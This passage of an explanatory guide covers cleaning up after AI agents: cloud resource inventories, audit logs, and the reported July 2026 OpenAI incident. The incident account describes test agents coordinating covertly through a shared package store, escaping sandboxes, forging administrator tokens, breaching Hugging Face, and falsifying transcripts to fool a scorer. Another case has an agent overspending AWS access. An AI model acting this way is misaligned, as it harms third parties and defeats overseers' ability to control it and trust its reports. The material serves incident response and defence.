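Grigorev accepts the blame for approving the command, and now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands personally. The state file is now in AWS storage instead of on one laptop, and a nightly job makes a backup that Terraform doesn't manage. By the time of the interview, the second website had its own Terraform project, so destroying one project would leave the other intact. Grigorev kept both in the same AWS account because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person, but would use separate accounts for a larger team.

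### Two errors of cleanup

A cleanup can miss resources the agent made or delete ones that belong to someone else. Let *A* be the set of agent-made resources that the operator wants to remove, and *D* the set that the cleanup deletes. The *leftovers* are the members of *A* that are not in *D*, and the *wrong deletions* are the members of *D* that are not in *A*.

Suppose the agent made 12 of the 60 resources in the ticket company's cloud account, staff made the other 48, and the engineer wants to remove all 12 of the agent's. The table compares three ways of choosing what to delete, using invented counts.

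| What the engineer deletes | Total deleted | Leftovers | Wrong deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything with the session's tag | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Everything created on the two days when the engineer remembers the agent working | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Everything that looks idle | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The tag search misses a server in another region, a server that a scaling group started, and a resource that can't carry tags. It doesn't delete any of the staff's resources, because none of them have the tag.

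Without tags or another inventory, the engineer has to use each resource's age or activity to guess who made it. Deleting by date removes eight of the agent's resources and five that colleagues created on the same days. It misses four of the agent's resources because the agent started work an evening earlier than the engineer remembers. Deleting idle resources does worse, since it leaves the server that is still processing the old orders running and removes one that looks abandoned because the finance manager uses it only once a month.

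Deleting only resources that are both recent and idle would spare more of the staff's resources but leave more of the agent's. To reduce both errors, the engineer needs better information about who created each resource. A later section describes how to rebuild a lost inventory from logs. The DataTalks.Club case shows that a wrong inventory can be worse than a missing one, because the old state file gave Terraform a precise list of the wrong resources.

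Tools that look for waste have the same weakness as deleting whatever looks idle. *AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026) gives instructions for an agent to search an AWS account for idle and untagged resources and write commands to clean them up. This is a good way to find candidates for deletion, but a missing tag may only mean that a colleague forgot to add one, so someone who knows the account should check each command before running it.

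The two errors also differ in how easily the engineer can correct them. A leftover server costs money and may still be running the agent's programs, but the engineer can delete it later, whereas a deleted database may be lost permanently. If the engineer isn't sure who owns a server, they can stop it instead of deleting it, which ends its programs and keeps its disk. Grigorev does this with the test copies of the database, paying only for storage while they are stopped. The engineer can then ask colleagues about the server and delete it if nobody claims it after a week or so. A later section covers handing over any of the agent's resources that are worth keeping.

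Stopping a server can interrupt a colleague's work, so after a routine reset it may be better to ask first. After a prompt injection, the engineer should stop a suspicious server immediately, because it could do more damage the longer it runs.

### Deletion order, protection and expiry dates

The engineer should first delete anything that creates other resources. If the agent set up an Auto Scaling group, the group will replace each deleted server until the engineer deletes the group or sets its size to zero. For the same reason, if a template created a set of resources, it is better to delete the whole set through the template service than one resource at a time.

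Deletion order also matters, because AWS will not delete a network that still contains servers or a permissions policy that a role still uses. tryaudex detaches the policies from each role, deletes the role, and deletes the policies last. It deletes other resources in the order the search returned them, so it may try to delete a network before the server inside it. That attempt fails, and the user has to run the cleanup again. To allow for this, the program records what it has deleted and what failed, so that a later run can continue.

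*Deletion protection* is a setting that makes the provider block deletion of a resource until someone turns the setting off. Grigorev turned it on for the database in both Terraform and AWS after the incident. tryaudex checks for it on servers and on sets of resources created from a template, skips the protected ones, and prints the command to remove the protection.

Deletion protection gives a person time to notice a mistake, but Grigorev points out that anyone with the right permissions can still turn it off from the command line. An agent with those permissions could do the same, or could protect its own servers, which would make the later cleanup fail. The operator can prevent both by not giving the agent permission to change the setting.

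An *expiry date* limits leftovers even when the inventory is incomplete. Google Cloud, for example, can delete a server automatically after a running time set at creation. For many other resources, an expiry date is only a tag, which has no effect unless a scheduled job reads it and deletes the resource. That job needs its own permission to delete resources. It can delete something a colleague has started to use, so it should warn a named person a few days in advance and let them extend the date.

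### What abandoned resources cost

In May 2026 an agent tried to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure, to index it. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, quotes the agent explaining that its AWS key would expire the following week. The key's expiry would not have stopped any servers the agent had started.

The operator had given the agent full access to AWS. According to InfoQ, the agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services. It then applied its template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole set each time. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to the operator's card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 participants estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

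AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours late, and its budget alerts use the same data, so they can arrive after most of the money is spent. The bill is also a poor inventory on the day of a reset, because it may not yet show a server that the agent started that morning. AWS's request log records a new server within minutes, so InfoQ recommends setting alerts on creation requests before giving an agent its first credential. With that alert, the ticket company's engineer would have heard about the rented server while the agent was still working.

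Figures for the wider cost of leftover cloud resources are weak. TechInformed reports on a 2026 survey by Flexera, which sells software for managing technology costs. The 753 cloud users and decision-makers surveyed estimated that their organisations wasted 29 percent of their cloud spending. The share rose for the first time in five years, which Flexera linked partly to AI. But the figure is self-reported and covers every kind of waste, including servers that people set up deliberately but made too large. Large companies can also take months to notice a cost. TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026) reports that Amazon missed one overrun for five months, although that money was spent on using a model, not on abandoned servers.

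An agent can create cloud costs even when its task has nothing to do with the cloud. In *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services He Never Asked For*, Tom Smith (2026) reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on a computer. The agent fixed it but also signed Posta up for AWS services, and he wasn't sure what else it had changed. Smith doesn't report a cost, and Solo.io has a commercial interest in the story because it makes software for controlling agents.

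The case is still useful because few people would set up session tags, a Terraform project or a dedicated cloud account before asking an agent to repair their own computer. Solo.io responded with a tool, described in *Introducing agentdesktop*, that lists the AI programs on a company's computers and can restrict which websites their commands may reach. The list does not include cloud services that those programs create, so someone in Posta's position would still have to search the AWS account. Blocking AWS with the tool could have stopped the sign-up, provided the agent had no other way to reach AWS.

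## The July 2026 clean-up at OpenAI that did not hold

In July 2026 OpenAI had to clean up after a large number of its own agents, which had taken control of a shared server. The company revoked their credentials, rebuilt the server and restarted its tests on 7 July. A day later, new agents were misusing the rebuilt server, and by 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered this only after an alert on 19 July, when it began a second, much larger clean-up.

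The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The company published a shorter web account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the same day.

### A message board in the package store

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, many of which have no internet access. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI ran a *package store*, an internal server that fetches software packages from the internet and keeps copies. The store used JFrog's Artifactory, and many agents shared one credential for it.

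The agents were supposed to work separately. On 12 May, one agent was missing a file it needed for its task and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own. The shared credential let every agent write files that the others could read, so they didn't need a security flaw to do this.

Destroying an agent's sandbox did not remove its notes from the store, so later agents could read methods and credentials that earlier ones had found. By late June some agents had gone beyond their sandboxes, reached the internet and gained administrator rights over the store.

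OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this at the time. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts both incidents among the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

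### The first clean-up

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised storage areas, plug-ins that could run commands, and changed settings. OpenAI then took these steps:

1. On 5 July it took the store offline, preserved the store's contents and revoked the agents' credentials.
2. Early on 6 July it brought a rebuilt store online. New sandboxes no longer received the shared credential. Over the two days OpenAI also blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and limited the requests they could make.
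3. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog.
4. On 7 July it resumed its cybersecurity tests.

This clean-up was careful in several ways. OpenAI preserved evidence and replaced the whole server, which is more reliable than deleting only the accounts and plug-ins that responders had found. Some of the new restrictions also worked, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July.

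Accounts differ on whether OpenAI meant to delete the messages. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists deleting the messages among the steps OpenAI took. OpenAI's web account calls the clearing of the board a "side effect" of the rebuild. The web account is probably more accurate, because it fits OpenAI's statement that the leaders of the response did not know about the board. If they had cleared the board deliberately, they would have had a reason to check whether it came back.

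OpenAI blocked access to the affected part of the store and left JFrog to repair the software, so Willison's statement that OpenAI patched the flaw is inexact. Three weeks later, JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) described the company's work with OpenAI on the flaws.

### What returned and what was new

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, an agent used it to reach the public internet. That afternoon an agent made the first entry in what became a new message board, where agents now put their messages in folder names instead of in files.

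The rebuilt store let agents create these folders without logging in, so removing the shared credential did not stop them. Anonymous requests are also harder to trace because they carry no account name.

ToolsLib (2026) reports that JFrog later fixed several flaws that together could be critical if a customer allows anonymous access. That setting is off by default, and JFrog does not recommend it for live systems. OpenAI doesn't explain why its rebuilt store accepted anonymous requests. One possible reason is that agents still had to install packages after losing the shared credential. On 9 July the store also issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Agents failed to turn them into administrator tokens, but the tokens could have outlasted any sandbox by months.

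The table separates what the first clean-up removed from what it left in place.

| Item | After the first clean-up | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' credentials | Revoked, with the shared credential withheld from new sandboxes | Agents used the store without logging in |
| Unauthorised accounts and plug-ins | Left behind with the old store | Agents later created new administrator accounts |
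| The flaw that gave administrator rights in June | Blocked | Agents found a different flaw |
| Old messages | Erased by the rebuild | Agents started a new board |
| A shared store that agents could write to | Still in place | It held the new board |
| The store's own internet connection | Still in place, with tighter rules | Agents reached the internet through it |
| The test and its unsolved tasks | Unchanged | Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass |

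The later intrusion depended on flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about on 6 July, so the responders could not have fixed them. But the responders could have known about the message board, because colleagues had already seen it, and they knew that the store connected agents that were supposed to be separate.

### The second clean-up

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know who was behind it. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and begun replacing other secrets as a precaution.

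Revocation ended access for some of OpenAI's agents while they were still running. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes how they reacted. One agent found that its token no longer worked and considered making a new one. Another took an error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. The agents would have used any new credential they could get.

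OpenAI's own monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package store at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, took control of a machine that ran the store, and created another administrator account. The damage done in that time shows why an operator should stop the old run before taking inventory, although the responders first had to work out which run was responsible.

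In a separate test that day, another model found material for the store's *signing key* that earlier agents had left in an area anyone could read. Anyone with this key can sign new tokens. The model made itself an administrator token, and the store accepted it. Deleting accounts and revoking tokens one at a time cannot end this kind of access, so the operator has to replace the key, which makes the server reject everything signed with the old one.

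According to OpenAI's log, the key was stolen on 13 July, a week after the rebuild, so the first clean-up could not have removed the stolen copy. The copy survived because the store kept what one agent had saved, and agents in later tests could read it.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. The administrator account that an agent had created on the afternoon of 19 July lasted until 00:55, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the test.

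OpenAI also wiped the machines it knew were compromised and started rebuilding the surrounding cluster, its database and its storage. It blocked the test from running anywhere in the company and at first denied its research sandboxes all outbound network access. It then removed the package store from that environment altogether, which it had not done on 6 July.

The clean-up also covered the model behind most of the intrusion. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work using that family of models and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version that its earlier inventory had missed. This was the second incomplete inventory, even though the whole company was working on the response.

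According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI started revoking affected credentials on 19 July, but OpenAI's report does not state how many of the 956 secrets the company replaced.

### A request to revoke what was already revoked

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at another company. Only Hugging Face could revoke them, so OpenAI asked it to. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response.

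The request also made both companies realize they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Hugging Face now confirmed that the name of OpenAI's package store appeared in its investigation. OpenAI made its involvement public the next day.

An operator that finds another company's credential during a clean-up should therefore report it even if it has probably stopped working. The issuer may know when and where someone used it, which the operator's own records may not show.

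### Three explanations for the failure

The 5 July inventory was incomplete. It left out the message board, which two groups of OpenAI's staff had seen. The responders reported one unauthorised account, while OpenAI's later log lists two. The log also records agents exchanging messages on a second package store on 17 June, and OpenAI does not mention what happened to that store in its account of the first clean-up.

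These gaps only partly explain the failure, because replacing the main store removed its message board and both accounts whether or not anyone had listed them. The gaps mainly affected the decision to restart. If the responders had known that agents were sharing methods, they could have checked whether new agents could still do so, and they might have kept the tests off for longer.

The shared service that survived the clean-up explains more of the failure. Agents in the new tests shared one store, where they could write data and see traces of what other agents had downloaded. According to METR, some agents learned from those traces that others were running before exchanging any messages with them. The store was also the agents' main way to reach the internet. A few agents passed files through outside services, but METR judged that these channels carried only a small share of the communication.

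There is also strong evidence that the new instances had the same tendencies as the old ones. With the old messages gone, agents founded two boards on 8 July, about five hours apart. The founder of the second, larger board did not know about the first. OpenAI had trained the main model while the original board and the unauthorised internet access existed. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of that model's training runs.

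The new agents also faced the same test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security weaknesses. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that rarely gives up and cannot pass by permitted means is likely to try other means.

Nobody has published an experiment that would separate the last two explanations, such as one that runs the same model on the same tasks with a separate store for each agent. The two explanations are compatible, because the agents could not have formed this board without a shared place to write, but having one would not by itself have made them use it that way.

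A better teardown would have given each agent its own copy of the shared store and destroyed that copy with the agent's sandbox. No other agent could then have read its notes or found the signing key there. This would also have covered most of the gaps in the inventory. Erasing one common store between tests would have helped less, because METR reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and those running at the same time could still have used the store to communicate.

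Separate stores would cost more to run, and any store with an internet connection could still give its agent a way out. A store that agents can only read from would be cheaper, but someone would have to approve the packages in advance.

Teardown cannot change what a model learned in training, but an operator can also change the task or the instructions, which may greatly affect the model's behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the standing instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes related experiments as preliminary, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. An operator who restarts the same model with the same unsolvable tasks and instructions has little reason to expect different behaviour.

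### What OpenAI has committed to change

OpenAI's plan is most detailed on isolation. High-risk code must run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate network restrictions on the sandbox and on the cluster around it. High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cache of web content that certain tasks need. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. This deals with the package store, but the cache is another shared service, and agents had already misused an earlier one in May. Anything agents can write to the new cache will need the same checks.

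The plan contains much less on credentials. OpenAI will monitor identity and access activity more consistently, and in its web account it promises tighter control over access to model weights. It does not commit to giving each agent its own short-lived credential or to replacing exposed secrets within a set time. Either measure would have limited what was left behind in this incident.

Automated monitors will read the models' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test kept running after responders had found the message board. OpenAI is also building tools to stop every test of a given type at once, which could shorten a delay like the one on 19 July.

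New escalation rules will cover unauthorised coordination between agents and specify who may stop a run or approve a restart. They address the early July failure most directly, because the company had information about the board that did not reach the people who decided to resume.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI applied the monitors to a known incident after improving their ability to detect this kind of behaviour, and they may do less well on a new kind of message board.

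### What the published account leaves out

WIRED points out that OpenAI has not explained why staff who knew about the board did not tell its security leaders. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". When WIRED asked about this, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, early signals could have triggered a faster response. OpenAI's two accounts differ on this point, since the web account says the signals *should* have done so. WIRED also notes that OpenAI doesn't explain why its systems raised an alert only the day after the outage.

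The technical report omits the agents' original instructions, code samples and real messages, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's web account quotes some messages, but neither account gives the instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed them between the June tests and the restart on 7 July.

Outside checks of the clean-ups are also limited. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. METR had wide access to the agents' records, but its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes, and it saw only one agent's record from before the store was wiped. The claim that the first rebuild erased every old message therefore rests on OpenAI's own statement. Regulators may not be able to check the clean-ups either, since The Next Web's *OpenAI says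 earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach.

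## Reconstructing an agent's footprint from logs it did not write: Hugging Face, July 2026

An operator who has no tags, state file or other inventory has to build one from records of what the agent did. A starting point is the agent's transcript, which is the saved text of its conversation, tool calls and results. However, the agent's own software writes the transcript, usually to a file the agent can edit. An *audit log* is a record kept by the system the agent acted on, such as a cloud provider's list of the requests it received. The agent can't change this log unless it has permission to, so the operator should base the inventory on audit logs wherever they exist.

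### Transcripts that agents can change

In the experiments on three coding agents described earlier, Li and colleagues also tested whether the agents could alter their own transcripts. With permission checks off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite the files. Gemini CLI's transcript had no protection either, and the agent refused only because it blocks a certain way of writing shell commands.

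The researchers also added a forged entry to a saved session and then resumed it. All three products loaded the entry as a message from the user in all eight runs per product. The products ignored entries in the wrong format, so they check an entry's format but not who wrote it. An engineer who resumes an old session to find out what the agent did could therefore give the agent a forged instruction.

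These tests show that agents can change transcripts, but not how often they do. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because a different command had run. The automated search for such cases missed at least one that METR knew about, so the true share is probably higher.

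The falsifications METR found were small tests. The agents wanted to fool the scoring program, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Many also had impossible tasks, so 7 percent is not an estimate for ordinary agents. But an engineer who built an inventory from a falsified transcript would list a command that never ran and miss the one that did.

Transcripts can also be incomplete without tampering. Most of the transcripts METR studied were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because container resets had wiped the most recent entries.

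### The logs Hugging Face had

Hugging Face had to investigate agents that it did not run and could not identify. It published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, two weeks after it cut off the agents' access.

Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion mainly from the agents' own logs. The agents had used a code sandbox outside both OpenAI and Hugging Face as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as saying that it matched these entries to commands and compared them with its own platform logs. The platform logs came from its API and from the machines and containers that process datasets.

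The agents had administrator rights on the outside sandbox and could have changed its logs, so it was essential to compare those logs with Hugging Face's own records. An action that appears in both is well supported, but one that appears only in the sandbox logs still needs to be investigated.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions the agent took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Its animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 and divides the activity into nine phases. The agent may have taken other actions that Hugging Face did not recover.

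Most of the agents' actions failed or achieved nothing, so the intrusion required less clean-up than their number suggests. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, so those attempts left nothing to remove. But the agents did read one stored object containing 136 keys, all of which had to be considered for revocation.

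Hugging Face also checked the current state of its systems, a check that doesn't depend on the agents' logs. The agents had obtained permission to change source code, so the company looked for unauthorised changes and found none. It also compared the digital fingerprints of its published software packages with the expected ones, and they matched.

### How AI helped with the reconstruction

Hugging Face had AI agents analyse the log of 17,600 actions because going through it by hand was impractical. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days.

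Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety systems blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An operator who expects to use AI for this work should test a suitable model before an incident.

The model helped the clean-up most by decoding the agents' data. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25 percent of the exposed secrets because the agents had encoded their data. Decoding it recovered four times as many. If Hugging Face had revoked only the credentials from the simple search, the other three quarters would have stayed valid.

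### Statements that Hugging Face later corrected

When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, it was still assessing the effect on customers. The timeline included the results of that assessment, but the company later had to correct parts of the timeline.

One correction concerned customer data. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the earlier wording, which described the content the agents accessed as test solutions stored in five datasets. The corrected version, quoted by Schneier, describes five datasets "whose names and files suggest a connection" to the tests and their solutions. The company no longer claimed to know that all five held answers.

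Hugging Face also clarified that the recovered activity spans about four and a half days, but the agents were inside its infrastructure for only about two and a half. METR reports that agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on 10 July and began requesting access to private datasets, a day before they entered the production systems. A log search that started with the break-in on 11 July would miss those requests.

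According to a correction on 30 July, an unknown third party had set up the outside sandbox on rented infrastructure, and the maintainers of the ExploitGym test had no part in running it. An investigator needs to identify the sandbox's owner correctly because that is the person who can preserve its logs and wipe the machine. Dubach argues that dated corrections like these are a good sign, since they preserve what the company knew at each stage.

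### Six days with OpenAI's transcripts

METR carried out its investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could request data and question the company's researchers, but they could not search its infrastructure themselves.

METR worked mainly from a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is likely to miss agents that did something nobody was looking for. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had interacted with the board and found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

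The investigators checked how complete the set was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, but that the set contained only a little over 90 percent of it because parts of some transcripts were missing. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of around five percentage points, but the method takes little work and can be used by any operator with two records of the same events. The ticket company's engineer could pick entries from the cloud provider's log and check whether each one appears in the agent's transcript.

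METR had access to information that Hugging Face did not. Hugging Face's timeline describes the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent", but METR counted about 700 agents taking part. An operator carrying out a reset needs that number to know how many runs to stop. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal test solutions, while METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

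METR's analysis concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the analysis could not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May. Its coverage also ended six days before agents got into OpenAI's stored secrets, so nobody could use it as an inventory for OpenAI's clean-up. Whether the agents had used the board to attack other companies was outside the agreed scope.

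Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator rights over the machines that held it. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed, and considered it unlikely that they had changed the board significantly.

The investigators also had to rely on AI for most of the reading, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. Hugging Face avoided that risk by using GLM-5.2, which had no known part in the attack, but GLM-5.2 could also have made ordinary errors.

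The published accounts partly depend on each other. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI says the METR and Redwood assessment informed its own analysis. Agreement among these accounts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among investigators who had worked separately.

### From a log to an inventory

Most resets involve far fewer actions than this. When the agent worked in a cloud account, the engineer can turn the provider's audit log into an inventory in four steps:

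1. Find every successful request in which the agent's identity created something.
2. Add any identity that the agent created or signed in as, and search for that identity's requests too. Repeat until a search turns up no new identities.
3. Remove everything that was later deleted, whoever deleted it.
4. Compare the result with what exists in the account now, in every region.

In mathematical terms, let *I*₀ contain only the agent's identity. Each round of the second step gives

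*I*ₙ₊₁ = *I*ₙ ∪ { every identity that a member of *I*ₙ created or signed in as }

The search ends when *I*ₙ₊₁ = *I*ₙ. The expected leftovers are everything that members of this final set created and no one has deleted.

Suppose the ticket company's agent had its own identity in the cloud account, called `report-agent`, and the log for one morning contained these six invented entries:

| Time | Identity | Request | Result |
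|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | `report-agent` | Create server `small-1` | Allowed |
| 09:20 | `report-agent` | Create identity `batch-worker` | Allowed |
| 09:21 | `report-agent` | Create access key for `batch-worker` | Allowed |
| 09:40 | `report-agent` | Delete server `small-1` | Allowed |
| 09:52 | `batch-worker` | Create server `big-1` | Allowed |
| 10:05 | `batch-worker` | Create database `orders-copy` | Denied |

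A search for `report-agent` finds a server, an identity and a key. The server is already gone, so an engineer who stopped here would conclude that no servers were left. Searching for `batch-worker` finds `big-1`, which is still running and costing money. The database request failed, so there is no database to remove. No entry shows `batch-worker` creating another identity, so the search ends.

After subtracting `small-1`, the engineer expects to find `batch-worker`, its key and `big-1`. All three are in the account, but so are an unattached disk and a server called `web-2`. Both count as "unknown" until the engineer establishes where they came from. The disk's details show that the provider created it with `small-1` and kept it when the agent deleted that server. A colleague had set up `web-2` the year before, and the log doesn't go back that far.

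The engineer should match deletions to creations by the provider's unique identifier, because names can be reused. If the agent deleted a server called `report` and then created another with the same name, an engineer matching by name could cross the second one off the list while it was still running.

An item may also be in the log but missing from the account. It may have expired, or the engineer may be looking in the wrong region.

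### Gaps in the log, and how to close them

Creation requests cover only part of the footprint. An agent can give an outside account access to an existing database, or replace a script that runs every night, without creating any resource. Cloud providers generally log permission changes by default, so the engineer can search for those in the same way, but customers often have to switch on logging for reads and writes of individual files. This logging can produce a huge number of entries and be expensive, so limiting it to places that hold secrets or programs is reasonable. It can't capture activity from before it was switched on, and without it the engineer may have to assume that the agent read every secret it had permission to read.

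Log entries also take time to arrive. If the ticket company's engineer had searched at 09:53, the entry for `big-1` might not have been there yet. As with the list of keys, the engineer should search once at the start of the reset and again after the agent's last credential has stopped working and the provider's longest stated delay has since passed.

Providers delete old log entries after a set period. Suppose the log goes back 90 days and the agent created a key 100 days ago. The fourth step still reveals the key, because it is in the account, but the log no longer shows who created it. Copying the log to long-term storage from the agent's first day prevents this.

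When an agent shares credentials with people, the log mixes its requests with theirs. The engineer can try to separate them by time, network address and the software that sent each request, but an agent on the engineer's own laptop may match the engineer's requests on all three. The best remedy is to give each agent its own identity. If several runs use that identity at once, each run also needs its own session name in the log. Separate identities don't help when an agent finds and uses someone else's password, so the engineer has to ask that person which requests were theirs.

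An agent with enough permissions could also erase the log or turn logging off. Li and colleagues call for an *append-only* log of every tool call, kept outside the agent. Nobody can change or delete existing entries in such a log. The log should belong to a separate account whose credentials the agent never holds, and entries should go there as they are made. OpenAI's copy of the message board came too late to give this protection. With an alert for any change to the logging settings, the engineer would know if an agent tried to turn logging off.

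Append-only storage preserves false entries along with true ones. If an agent controls the machine that runs its commands, it may be able to make a log of tool calls show a command that never ran, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts. The operator therefore also needs the cloud provider's log, which lists the requests the provider received. Dubach recommends recording tool calls, identity events and network events on one clock so that investigators can line them up. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them and could check its method against only 20 exact times.

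Li and colleagues also want each log entry to link an action to the input that caused it. With such a link, the ticket company's engineer could trace the email of sales figures back to the customer's comment, then search for everything else the comment had led to.

An agent's actions at other companies are the hardest to reconstruct, because those companies hold the logs. The ticket company's cloud log would not show that the agent had registered a webhook with the payment firm. If all the agent's outside traffic goes through a gateway the operator controls, the gateway's log at least shows which companies to contact. But those companies may not have kept useful records, or may be unwilling to share the ones they have.

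Even a thorough investigation can miss copies of data held elsewhere. In September 2026, independent investigators found a large collection of the agents' code and data on a public link-shortening service. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes more than 80,000 reassembled pieces, some of which contained Hugging Face's API keys. The pieces had been public for over two months. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such services but did not know about this list of links. It told the investigators that the pieces duplicated material it already had, and that it had revoked the keys in July, so the keys in the copies it had missed no longer worked.

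## Evicting human intruders: Cloudflare in 2023 and Trivy in 2026

Security teams had been removing human intruders from company networks for years before anyone had to reset an AI agent, and the two jobs have a lot in common. After a week inside, an intruder may have several stolen passwords, a spare account and a hidden program that reconnects by itself. If the company misses even one of these, the intruder can use it to restore the rest.

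*Eviction* means removing an intruder from every place at once, so that they can't use any remaining access to regain the rest. *Eviction Strategies Tool*, a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), contrasts eviction with *eradication*, which focuses on technical remains such as malicious software. An intruder with a stolen password may still be able to log in after a team deletes every malicious program, so the team also has to *rotate* its credentials, which means issuing new ones and cancelling the old ones.

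### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare runs a large network that carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. Its staff sign in through Okta, a company that manages logins. On 18 October 2023, Cloudflare discovered an attack that used a token stolen from Okta. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that a quick response contained the attack.

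A month later, an attacker got in with credentials from the same breach. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the breach had exposed thousands of credentials. Cloudflare had meant to rotate them all but missed one access token and three service accounts (accounts for programs rather than people). The token allowed remote access to the system that holds Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. One account had administrator rights over the bug tracker, another gave access to source code, and the third belonged to a separate AWS environment.

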